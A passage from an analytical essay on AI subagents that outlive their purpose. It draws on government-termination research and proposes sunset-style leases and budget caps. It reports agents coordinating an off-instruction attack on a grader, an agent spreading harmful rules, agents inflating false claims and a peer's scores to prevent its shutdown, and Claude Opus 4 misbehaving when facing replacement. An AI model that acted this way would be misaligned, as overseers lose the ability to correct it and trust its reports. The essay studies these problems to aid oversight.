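Even so, the board stayed in use. A new coordinator was directing agents on 13 July, the day signatures appeared, and later agents found the messages still there. Traffic shrank, however. Of the roughly 70,000 text messages that the investigators could sort by type, fewer than 400 date from after 13 July, although thousands of later entries remain unsorted.

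### Why the incident may not be typical

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Some agents given impossible tasks had budgets that lasted for days. Because they could never finish, they were in much the same position as an agent with a standing role. One of them admitted that the attack was outside its instructions, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

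Most subagents have tasks they can finish, so they should have less reason to recruit others or continue a project. But an operator can easily create an impossible task without noticing, as ExploitGym's developers did.

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group in the incident was. Wijk and colleagues could trace almost all of a sample of 100 messages to particular agents, so it is fairly certain who wrote what. It is much less certain how much the coordination helped, because the agents never found a general way past the grader in the period under study and there was no similar group without a board for comparison.

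### Unsafe rules and forgotten programs

Smaller studies show the same kinds of inheritance in less dramatic forms. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents with email, chat and lasting memory files for two weeks in February 2026, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added rules that required Ash to do harmful things. Ash refused about half the time at first, but complied once the researcher had reworded the rules. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained it, although no person had told it to. One agent also taught another how to download research papers. Its first instructions failed because the second agent's machine had different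 software, so the two had to adapt them.

Two agents told each other about their experiences with a researcher who had been probing their files, and the more trusting one said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about this in its memory files, so this safer policy may have ended with the conversation. The harmful constitution was more likely to last because Ash had saved a link to it.

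Some work continued without an agent. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and watch for changes, Ash started two programs with no stopping condition, reported success and moved on. Like the forgotten script that might have kept the test watcher running, such programs can continue without a successor agent or a motive. By contrast, two agents instructed to reply to each other's messages stopped by themselves after about an hour, during which they designed a coordination protocol.

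Ash also gave conflicting signs of wanting to preserve its memory. Under pressure from a researcher whose name it had published, it agreed to leave the chat server but refused to delete its memory file, saying that doing so would make it "cease existing as a coherent agent". But it deleted all its lasting files when another researcher, posing as its owner, told it to.

### Notes that grow and notes that nobody reads

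In the AI Village, a false claim grew through the agents' memory files, according to Kozobarich. During a project on global poverty, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking who qualified for benefits. The charity sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and saved a reminder to mention it in future messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

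A correction does not always change what the agents have recorded. They once voted a member out of a game after that member had a technical fault. An administrator confirmed the fault, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that the member had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

But most of what the Village's agents write for their successors has little effect. They write guides for newcomers without directing newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons they had already recorded. This has not changed now that they can search the Village's history. The system loads an agent's memory file automatically, so the file influences the next session, but a guide helps only if an agent thinks to look for it. On the July board, the successor asked for the founder's notes because it had the same task and an obvious use for them.

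Kozobarich draws a comparison with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents can leave written objects behind. These objects made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and reworked them. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on groups of agents, points out that TerraLingua's agents have limited lifespans, so information must spread between agents or remain in the world to last.

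Written rules can also accumulate while all the original agents are still present. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time on procedure than on policy.

It is less clear how well norms take hold in very large groups. Najarro and colleagues cite an archive of Moltbook in which agents reinforced local norms and sometimes corrected one another, but Li, Li and Zhou found that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to each other. Agents might enforce a rule within one discussion without carrying it into the next.

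### Agents without a task

People had given the agents in the July incident and the Village something to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and told them in the prompt that they could do what they wanted. Each agent had a memory database and ran for ten cycles, and its final response in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. Szeider ran six models three times each.

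In seven of the 18 runs, including all six runs of GPT-5 and o3, the agent invented a project and worked on it over several cycles. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, used an idea from them to design a new algorithm, wrote code to test it and then planned how to fix the bugs. In the other 11 runs, the agents investigated or theorised about themselves.

An agent can therefore use its notes to keep a project going when nobody has asked for the work. A subagent whose task has ended might do the same if its operator leaves it running, though this seems to depend heavily on the model. But no agent tried to continue beyond its session, asked for more capabilities or complained about its interrupted existence. That counts against the strongest form of the goal-pursuit view. The test was limited, however, because the agents ran for only ten cycles, nobody threatened to stop them early, and they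 had no tools for acting outside the experiment. They also saw their full history in every cycle, so it is unclear from this study how much they would have continued from notes alone.

### Separating the notes from the model

A new agent may have a habit because it copied it, or because it would have developed the habit anyway. Suppose that an agent copies a habit from a predecessor that has it with probability c, and that an agent that does not copy it invents it with probability r. If a share x of the current agents has the habit, the share in the next generation is

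r + c(1 − r)x.

Over many generations, the share settles at r/(1 − c(1 − r)). With c = 0.8 and r = 0.1, that is about 36 per cent. If an operator clears all the notes once, the share falls to 10 per cent in the next generation, then climbs to 17, then 22, and eventually returns to 36. If r is zero, clearing the notes ends the habit permanently.

The improvised message boards seem to have had a high r, at least for those models and tasks. The alliances in SCARCE probably had a low r, since agents without memory formed none. The test watcher's habit of running every test twice should also have an r close to zero, because a new agent with no notes would have no reason to do it. So sceptics are right that clearing the notes can end a habit, but only if new agents are unlikely to reinvent it.

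Giving one model another model's history can separate the effect of the history from the effect of the model. Szeider did this for a different purpose. After the tenth cycle, he switched the model behind each agent and asked the new one to rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). With their own histories, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 all gave themselves a 1. With histories written by Claude Sonnet 4, their average ratings rose to 3.7, 5.3 and 9.3 respectively. Because the ratings all rose, but by very different amounts, the experiment suggests that both the history and the model can affect how an agent describes itself. It didn't test whether they affect working habits.

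A team could run a similar test on the watcher by giving the same job to the old and new models, with and without the old notes. If only the agents with the notes run every test twice, deleting one line from the notes should end the habit. If only the new model does so, with or without the notes, the cause is probably its training. If every version does it, the team should look at the instructions or check whether the original fault has come back.

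## Why people keep agents running after they are needed

An operator can usually end a project by stopping its agents and clearing their notes, but often nobody decides to do it, for reasons that may have nothing to do with how the agents behave.

Political scientists began studying the same problem in government in the 1970s. Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that officials rarely try to end a public programme and rarely succeed when they do. Two years later Peter deLeon listed six obstacles, which Birchall summarises in *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*. People dislike admitting that the thinking behind a programme was wrong, founders design organisations to last, programmes take on new purposes when the old ones lapse, defenders form coalitions, the law requires due process, and a replacement costs money to start.

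The coalitions and the cost of a replacement have fairly close counterparts among AI agents. A programme may also continue because nobody has the job of ending it, a cause that deLeon does not list.

### Clients who object

People who benefit from a service often have a stronger reason to defend it than anyone else has to end it. For nearly 50 years, patients, staff and the local community held off the US government's attempts to close the National Hansen's Disease Centre, which treated people with leprosy. Self-interest can also unite groups with little else in common. In *Afterward*, deLeon (1997) still counted these "strange bedfellows" among the main barriers to termination.

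But clients can object only if they know about a programme and hear in time that it is ending. After New Zealand's government changed in November 2008, the new ministers ended two climate programmes, one for government departments and one for local councils. Birchall interviewed 26 managers and designers of the programmes and found that the closures met little resistance. One official thought that few members of the public had understood what the departments were doing, and some departments were relieved that they no longer had to report. One council said it would have lobbied to keep the council programme if it had been warned.

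People who use a subagent's output may want to keep it after it is needed. For example, someone who likes the test watcher's morning summary might ask the team to keep the watcher running, even if the tests no longer matter. There is little public record of such requests, but users' attachment to whole models is well documented.

### The restoration and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 model. Users complained on Reddit, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August all paying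 users had it again, and OpenAI had promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, it gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that newer models now had the qualities users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again (Fortune, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

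The 0.1 per cent is small partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. It could still be about 700,000 people, if the base was close to the 700 million weekly users that Willison gives for August 2025.

The first protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, a much weaker effect than the leprosy patients and their allies had. OpenAI's users could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but neither was enough to save the model once the company had a replacement it was happy with.

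GPT-4o's only contribution to its own return was a manner that some users liked. OpenAI says these users' feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so part of what they were defending passed to the model's successors. This resembles selection among subagents, but based on users' tastes rather than an engineer's review.

### Models that Anthropic preserves

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains a promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gives four reasons:

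- Some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value particular models, even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

The first reason makes it harder to separate an agent's own aims from the decisions of the people in charge. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but it misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical options. Anthropic responded partly with training and partly by changing what happens to retired models, so the models' behavior under threat helped persuade people to preserve them.

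Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record any preferences they have about future models, but it did not commit to acting on the answers. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement, but it asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model.

Preserving a model is different from keeping it running, because stored weights do no work and use almost no computing time. The cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring them. Preservation might make retirement easier. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians put off closing an agency because the decision is hard to undo, but a company that has kept the weights can bring an AI model back.

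Anthropic did more than store Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, and to developers on request. Much of the service survived, as it does when many government agencies are terminated. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. Their attachment seems to have mattered a good deal, although Anthropic also wanted to act on the model's stated preferences and gave it a newsletter for its essays.

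### Software that depends on a subagent

The test watcher has no following like GPT-4o's, and if no person reads its reports, nobody will campaign to keep it. It is a role that somebody wrote into a prompt, and its operator can move it to another model without anyone noticing a change of personality.

But other software may still use the reports. A script might check the latest one before it publishes a new version of the program, and another agent might copy the figures into a weekly summary. Whoever closes the watcher then has to set up a substitute, which is a small-scale case of deLeon's obstacle of start-up costs. Developers already have to do this kind of work when a company retires a whole model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises them to switch their code to the recommended replacement as soon as possible.

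Software can also take longer than human clients to reveal that it still needs an agent. GPT-4o's users complained within a day, but a notice of closure has no effect on a script, which fails the next time it needs a report, perhaps weeks later. The team could pause the watcher for a week to see what breaks. That would catch anything that uses the watcher daily or weekly, but only about 23 per cent of the software that uses it once a month and 8 per cent of the software that uses it once a quarter.

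Uncertainty about whether anyone still depends on an agent can be enough to keep it running. Suppose a monitoring agent costs $10 a month, and shutting it down has a 5 per cent chance of breaking another team's release, which would cost $4,000 to fix. The expected cost of shutting it down is $200, the same as running it for twenty months. The engineer who shuts it down will also be blamed if something breaks, but is unlikely to be blamed for leaving it on.

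The software that depends on the watcher may itself be unnecessary. Suppose the second agent writes its summary from the watcher's reports, and the watcher reads the summary to decide what to test next. A count of requests would show both in constant use, even if no person wants either. Parkinson made the same point about officials who make work for each other. To learn whether either agent is needed, the team would have to trace the outputs to a person, or to something a person wants, and many companies would struggle to do so. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that only 49 per cent of organisations can audit every action their agents take.

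### Agents that nobody has to close

A programme can survive with only half-hearted support if closing it is nobody's priority. Japan kept isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most of them did not need to be isolated. Some experts defended the policy, but in Birchall's account it also lasted because patients were ambivalent and policymakers had more pressing concerns. It ended when a skilful leader took up the cause and won over key people.

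Birchall also describes a typology by Adam and colleagues that sorts organisations by how strongly they can resist closure and how much politicians would gain from closing them. Where both are low, the organisation survives, but precariously. Many unneeded subagents are probably in this position. They keep running because nobody has a reason to check on them, and they would be shut down as soon as somebody did, since nothing protects them.

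Surveys suggest that many companies do not keep track of their agents, though security vendors produced or paid for most of the figures. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, only 21 per cent of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

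Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* also reports that 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents on their networks, and that 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half must therefore have been highly confident and also found an unknown agent, since 68 + 82 − 100 = 50.

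Companies seem to take more care over starting agents than over shutting them down. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) reports that 59 per cent document what their agents are for and 68 per cent review their agents' permissions, but only about a fifth are confident that they decommission agents. Governments have a similar habit, according to research that Birchall cites, because starting programmes is more exciting than ending them.

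The 82 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. A company counts towards it after a single discovery in a year, and a company that has found an agent can at least decide what to do with it. An agent unknown to the IT department may also have an attentive owner in the sales team. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a claim by the vendor Reco that calls for the same caution and also covers AI tools in general, not only agents.

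Data from working systems avoid some of these problems. The vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180. The first figure includes some agents that are only waiting for their next run. An agent that runs once a quarter will have been idle for more than 60 days on about a third of days. It should never be idle for 180 days, so the second figure is a better guide to how many agents people have abandoned, although it could still include a few that run once a year.

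Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes a dormant agent "because in most companies nobody owns it". Arrakis did not measure this, and it has an interest in customers worrying about the problem. The data do show that many agents stay enabled long after anyone last used them. An agent that never runs does not spend tokens, expand its work or brief a successor, but it is dangerous because it keeps its access to company systems. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation.

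An abandoned agent that keeps running can spend money until somebody notices. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 107 enterprises by the news site VentureBeat. The survey found that 21 per cent relied only on checks made afterwards, such as reading logs, and could not stop an agent's spending in real time. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, even if VentureBeat chose the companies at random.

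The true share may be higher. A further quarter of the companies said they controlled spending by sending heavy work to cheaper models, which lowers the bill but does not stop a runaway agent. Large companies did not do clearly better than small ones. Among those with at least 10,000 employees, 18 per cent relied on after-the-fact checks, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Companies that rely on such checks could presumably stop an agent once somebody had read the log, but they have no way to stop it sooner. If nobody is responsible for the agent, it could be a long time before anyone reads the log.

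DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, wanted to give agencies enough incentive to evaluate their own programmes and end the ones that were not working. This is hard for officials whose jobs depend on the programme. It may be easier with a subagent, which has no job to lose and could report each month on who had used its work and whether it should stop. In the shutdown experiments, agents that knew of no peer rarely resisted their own shutdown, while many inflated a peer's scores, which suggests asking the subagent itself rather than another agent that works with it. The report would still have to go to a person with the authority to shut the subagent down.

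## Expiry dates for agencies and for agents

An agency or agent that nobody needs can carry on for years, because it continues until somebody decides to end it. A sunset provision reverses this default by ending an agency, law or grant of authority on a set date unless somebody renews it. American states have used sunset provisions for their agencies since 1976. These provisions have closed fewer agencies than many legislators hoped, but the accompanying reviews have often changed the agencies that survived.

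### How an agency expires in Texas

Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and Texas followed a year later. Texas law sets a date on which an agency will close unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps. The agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then investigate, starting with whether the state still needs the agency, and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. An agency that the Legislature does not continue has up to a year to wind up its business.

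The latest totals in the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* cover 603 reviews since 1977. The Legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of the reviews) and abolished another 54 (9 per cent) but transferred or merged their work. If each agency comes up for review every 12 years, about 1.3 per cent are abolished each year. That is well below the 3.8 per cent that Lewis found among federal agencies, most of which have no expiry date. The comparison is rough, because Lewis counted every kind of closure and Texas also reviews some bodies that it cannot abolish in this way. Still, an expiry date does not make an agency short-lived.

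By its own estimates, the commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and with a return of $17 for every dollar of the commission's funding since 1985. Closures account for less of this than one might expect, at least recently. According to the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025), nine of the 12 bodies in the last round were not subject to abolishment. Of the other three, the Legislature continued the prison and information technology departments and abolished the Texas Lottery Commission, whose work passed to the state's licensing department.

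The commission expects that round to save $135 million over five years. The prisons bill accounts for $151 million, more than the net total, mainly because it requires the department, which stayed open, to place inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner.

### What other states closed and what they changed

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) surveyed the 35 states that then had sunset laws. Stephens did the survey for Common Cause, a citizens' group that had campaigned for these laws. The states had carried out nearly 1,500 reviews. They closed almost one in five of the agencies they reviewed, modified one in three, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change.

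Some of the closures only removed defunct agencies from the records. Of the sixteen agencies Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one turned out to be functioning. The changes to surviving agencies were often more substantial. Florida tightened its medical board's disciplinary procedures after a review confirmed that the board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. In a third of the states, some agencies also corrected problems before a review began.

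Agency closures seem to have slowed quickly. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* reports 271 in the first six years and about 325 in total by January 1989, which leaves only about 54 for the next seven years. The two surveys behind these figures may have counted differently. Closures also did not necessarily shrink government, since Florida ended 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones.

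By 1990, 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. In most of the 12, part-time legislators with little professional staff struggled to carry out the required reviews. South Carolina kept its law until 1998. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), the state's auditors carried out 117 reviews over 20 years and recommended 15 terminations, but only two minor agencies were abolished. The legislature decided that the reviews cost far more than they saved.

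North Carolina's law ended because of lobbying as well as cost. In 1981 the state's sunset commission made recommendations about the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions objected. Legislators took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination. Colorado's legislators also considered a repeal bill that year but voted two to one to improve the law instead. They lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten and dropped the state auditor's slow audits. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes the state's first five years as trial and error that eventually became cost-effective.

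### Effects on spending

The evidence on spending suggests that sunset laws save money more through reviews than through closures. Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found from state spending and employment data that states with sunset programmes spent less while providing more services. The effect appeared to come from legislators overseeing officials, and it was strongest in states that reviewed all their agencies. States that chose to adopt and keep these laws may have differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is less certain than its likely source.

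*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a newer study from the Archbridge Institute, makes a much larger claim, that adopting a sunset provision was associated with a rise of about 27 per cent in a state's economic output per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that reviewing licensing boards caused so large a rise. The estimate shrank considerably when the researchers excluded states without a good match for comparison, which suggests that some early adopters were growing faster for other reasons.

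The gains tapered off about five years after adoption, which fits the slowdown in closures. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass the reviews.

### Routine renewals and crowded deadlines

A review can become a formality once agencies know how to pass it. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a study of laws with end dates, concludes that legislatures renewed most sunset legislation with little scrutiny when it expired. The problem is worse when a legislature has many agencies to review. In 1977 Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, or less than a minute each.

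Interested parties also know from an expiry date when to apply pressure. A third of the states in Stephens's survey heard only from licensed professionals during reviews. In 1979, Texas legislators adopted the fewest recommendations about lawyers and estate agents, the two groups that had contributed the most to campaigns.

The deadline creates a different problem when an agency is indispensable. In 2009 the bill to continue Texas's transport department failed, and the Texas Comptroller notes that legislators had to hold a short special session to keep the department open. Because such a bill has to pass, it is a good place to attach other measures. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests have used the process to expand government.

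Most of these problems are milder for a subagent, because no profession lobbies for it and an operator can restart it if shutting it down was a mistake. But routine renewal could be a worse problem, because a company may have far more agents to review than Alabama had agencies.

### What exists for agents and what is only proposed

The closest proposal to a sunset law is the "authority lease", from an op-ed of August 2026, Cyber Daily's *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*. Each agent would have permission to do one job for a fixed period. The lease would name a human owner, the purpose in ordinary language, the systems and actions the agent may use, the expiry date, and the evidence needed for renewal. The op-ed suggests trying 30-day leases on three agents. Five days before each expiry, the owner would have to report on four things:

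- whether the job still needs doing;
- whether any permissions could be removed;
- when people had to step in;
- how a mistake by the agent would affect the business.

The op-ed reports no results, and three agents would be too few to show much. A company could learn more by giving leases to a random half of its agents and comparing how many in each half were still running, and still useful, six months later. If agents persist mainly because of neglect, far fewer of those with leases should still be running.

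*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) is more technically detailed. Larsson, of the Stockholm company Agentflow, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under AITLP, every agent would have a contract that limits what it may do and spend, and no agent could give a subagent more authority than it has itself. An agent whose behaviour gradually went beyond its contract would be suspended until its principal authorised it to resume.

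An AITLP agent proves its identity with a certificate that lasts at most 90 days, with 30 recommended. Software automatically replaces each certificate before it expires, so this limit isn't a sunset provision. The expiry of the agent's contract matters more, because the agent must then retire. It stops accepting tasks, takes up to five minutes to finish current ones, writes a "testament" for its successor, notifies its principal and gives up its certificate.

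AITLP is an individual submission, not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless the author updates them, and this version's expiry date was 5 October 2026.

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, already lets a company grant permissions to an agent in an "access package" with an end date. As the date approaches, the software notifies the agent's sponsor, a person responsible for it, who can request an extension. That request can require fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. If the sponsor leaves the company, responsibility passes to the sponsor's manager.

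However, permissions that a company assigns directly, outside a package, have no expiry date, according to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*. An agent may also keep running and using tokens after it loses its permissions. Microsoft staff said in May 2026 that companies could require owners to confirm periodically that an agent was still needed, but that these checks were still manual (Microsoft, 2026).

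More automatic versions had reached preview by the autumn. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes one policy for periodic reconfirmation and another for unused agents. The second would catch many of the dormant agents that companies forget, but not the test watcher, which is active every day.

| Mechanism | What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Status in late 2026 |
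| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access package in Agent 365 | The agent's permissions | They lapse | Available |
| Microsoft's inactivity policy | An unused agent's identity | Software disables it after 90 days and deletes it after 455 | Preview |
| Authority lease | Permission to do the job | It lapses | Proposal |
| AITLP certificate | The agent's proof of identity | Software replaces it | Individual draft |
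| AITLP contract | The agent's mandate | The agent retires and leaves a testament | Individual draft |

### A 30-day lease for the test watcher

A lease that covers only one part of a subagent can easily fail to stop it. If the run ends but the role survives, a forgotten script can start the watcher again the next morning. If only the credentials expire, the watcher can spend all night retrying requests that fail. The design below therefore ends four things on day 30.

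| Part | On day 30 | If the owner renews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | The host program stops the watcher and every subagent it started | A new agent starts |
| Credentials | They stop working | The owner grants only the permissions that the job still needs |
| Memory | The notes move to an archive that no agent loads automatically | The new agent receives the items that the owner approved |
| Role | The host program deletes the watcher's schedule | The owner restates the purpose and the condition for stopping |

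The host program enforces the date, and neither the watcher nor its orchestrator can change it. Stopping the watcher's subagents at the same time also prevents an old agent from briefing a new one unseen, which is how the founder of the July 2026 message board briefed its successor.

An engineer on the team that needs the tests owns the lease. The host program sends the evidence on day 25 and a reminder on day 29. If the owner doesn't answer, the watcher stops, but the team can restore it from the archive for another 30 days. This grace period serves the same purpose as the year Texas gives a closing agency. Because of it, a missed deadline leaves the team without tests for a few hours, whereas a missed deadline in Texas required a special session.

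The owner should see evidence that comes from logs and from other people:

- whether the new version is out, which was the condition for stopping;
- how many real faults the watcher found, and how many of them somebody fixed;
- the tokens it used per fault, compared with the previous month;
- which people used its reports, directly or through other software;
- any shutdown requests it refused, and any tools or subagents it added.

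The first item would have been enough to stop the watcher in the original example. A watcher started on 1 June would have come up for renewal on 1 July and 31 July. The team had released the new version by 31 July, so the watcher would have stopped then instead of running into December.

The watcher could also submit a short account of its own work, like the self-evaluation that Texas requires, but the owner should not give it much weight. Repeated renewals can select for subagents that write flattering accounts. Suppose a quarter of a company's subagents write them, and owners renew 90 per cent of these subagents each month and 80 per cent of the others. After a year, those that write flattering accounts make up 58 per cent of the subagents that remain.

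Renewal should also include the option to continue an agent with changes. The states' experience suggests that most of the benefit will come from such changes, such as removing the watcher's dashboard or its second subagent. The first round may close many agents that people had forgotten. Later rounds will probably close fewer, but that alone would not mean that the leases had stopped working.

Thirty days is not right for every subagent. Suppose a review costs R, the subagent costs c a month, and companies need such a subagent for L months on average. With a review every T months, the reviews cost about RL/T over the subagent's useful life. After that, it runs unneeded for half an interval on average, which costs cT/2. The total is lowest when the two are equal, or

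T = √(2RL/c).

If the watcher costs $10 a month, the team needs it for ten months and a full review takes an hour at $100, the best interval between reviews is roughly a year. If a review takes five minutes, the best interval is about four months. For a subagent that costs $1,000 a month, an hour-long review is worth doing about every six weeks.

These intervals are based only on money, and a subagent with access to customer data is worth checking more often. They are also calculated as if somebody examines every subagent. A subagent on a lease expires without review if nobody asks to keep it, so short leases cost less than equally frequent reviews. The cheap watcher can therefore keep its 30-day lease if its owner spends only a minute or two on most renewals and does a full review once a year.

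### When the reviewer is another agent

A company with fifty subagents on 30-day leases has about 600 renewals to decide each year. Even at five minutes each, that takes 50 hours, and the obvious way to save time is to let an agent decide. But agents have inflated a peer's score when a low one would get the peer shut down, so letting them decide renewals could make every expiry date a formality.

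AITLP does not fully prevent this. The principal responsible for an agent can be another agent, and the most senior agents may create and terminate others. Decisions above a set level of impact need two approvals from different branches of the hierarchy, but neither approver has to be a person. AITLP's rule for unanswered requests is still worth copying. If an approver does not respond in time, the decision goes to somebody more senior, and silence never counts as approval.

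In the 30-day design, an agent may collect the evidence but may not renew a lease. It should run on a different model from the watcher, have no history with it, and not know what decision its figures will be used for. It could be allowed to let a lease lapse, because a wrong lapse is visible and easy to reverse, while a wrong renewal may go unnoticed for months.

Human owners can also approve renewals without thinking. A company could test for this by occasionally running a harmless subagent that does nothing useful and seeing whether its owner renews it. If most of these subagents are renewed, the company has Alabama's problem, and it would do better to run fewer subagents or give longer leases to the ones that are cheap to run.

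### Keeping what the watcher learned

Stopping the watcher every month could waste what it has learned, such as which tests fail at random and which machine is slow on Mondays. If each new agent needed three days to relearn this, the team would lose a tenth of every monthly lease.

The new agent needs a short file that loads automatically. An archive alone isn't enough, since agents in the AI Village seldom looked for the guides that earlier agents had written. In this design, the file holds dated facts, each with a way to check it, and any unfinished work the owner wants done. For example, "Test 14 failed six times in June without any change to the code" is useful to a successor, who can confirm it in a few minutes.

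Some knowledge will still be lost, because agents often leave out details that later matter. The team can look in the archive when a problem recurs. It could also measure the loss occasionally by giving two new agents the same week of work, one with the file and one without. If they do equally well, the file can be shorter.

### Stopping old habits from coming back

The file that preserves an agent's knowledge can also restore the behaviour that its lease was meant to end. In Larsson's example of an AITLP testament, a retiring invoice agent names its own next version as its successor and recommends creating a specialist in value added tax. Parkinson's civil servant A similarly sought more staff. Each generation of agents also inherits the lessons of all earlier ones, so outdated rules could build up as they did in Downs's ageing bureaus.

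Larsson includes safeguards against passing on errors. A successor must independently check what its predecessor learned before trusting it. Lessons that an agent worked out for itself must come with a record of the period and data behind them, and a rating of high, medium or low for how well they generalise. The successor must treat a low-rated lesson as a hypothesis. But the rating is part of the retiring agent's own testament, so a mistake that the agent was confident about could arrive with a high rating. The false warning about the grader in the July 2026 incident might well have done so.

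The 30-day design relies more on limiting what the watcher's successor inherits. The successor does not receive unexplained instructions, plans for more work, requests for a larger budget, or advice about which agents to create. Each inherited item expires after two leases unless the owner confirms it again.

This should weaken a copied habit but may not end it. In the earlier example, agents copied a habit with probability 0.8 and reinvented it with probability 0.1, and about 36 per cent of them eventually had it. If stricter notes cut the probability of copying to 0.2, the share settles at about 12 per cent. No filter can bring the share below 10 per cent, because that many agents would invent the habit anyway. To reduce it further, the team would have to change the model or the instructions.

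The watcher's double test runs are the easier kind of habit to remove. If the team had renewed the watcher in July to work on another version, its note would have had to include the reason for running every test twice, which was a particular fault. At the end of August the owner, who knew that an engineer had fixed the fault, could have deleted the line. The newer model that took over in October would then never have seen it.

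## Limits on what agents can spend

An expiry date limits how long a subagent runs, but the test watcher could still start a dozen helpers in the first week of a 30-day lease. A resource cap limits how much a subagent can use in that time. Caps on single agents are already common. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compares eight frameworks for building agents and finds that all of them can limit an agent's rounds of work and seven fully support token limits. But an agent that can start other agents can get around its own cap, because each new agent gets its own budget.

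### One budget for a family of agents

Suppose a parent agent has 1,000,000 tokens and starts two children with caps of 400,000 each. The first child then starts two more agents with caps of 150,000 each. If the caps are separate, every agent may spend its full cap regardless of what the others spend, but if the total is conserved, each agent's allowance comes out of the budget of the agent that started it.

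| Agent | May spend with separate caps | May spend with a conserved total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| First child | 400,000 | 100,000 |
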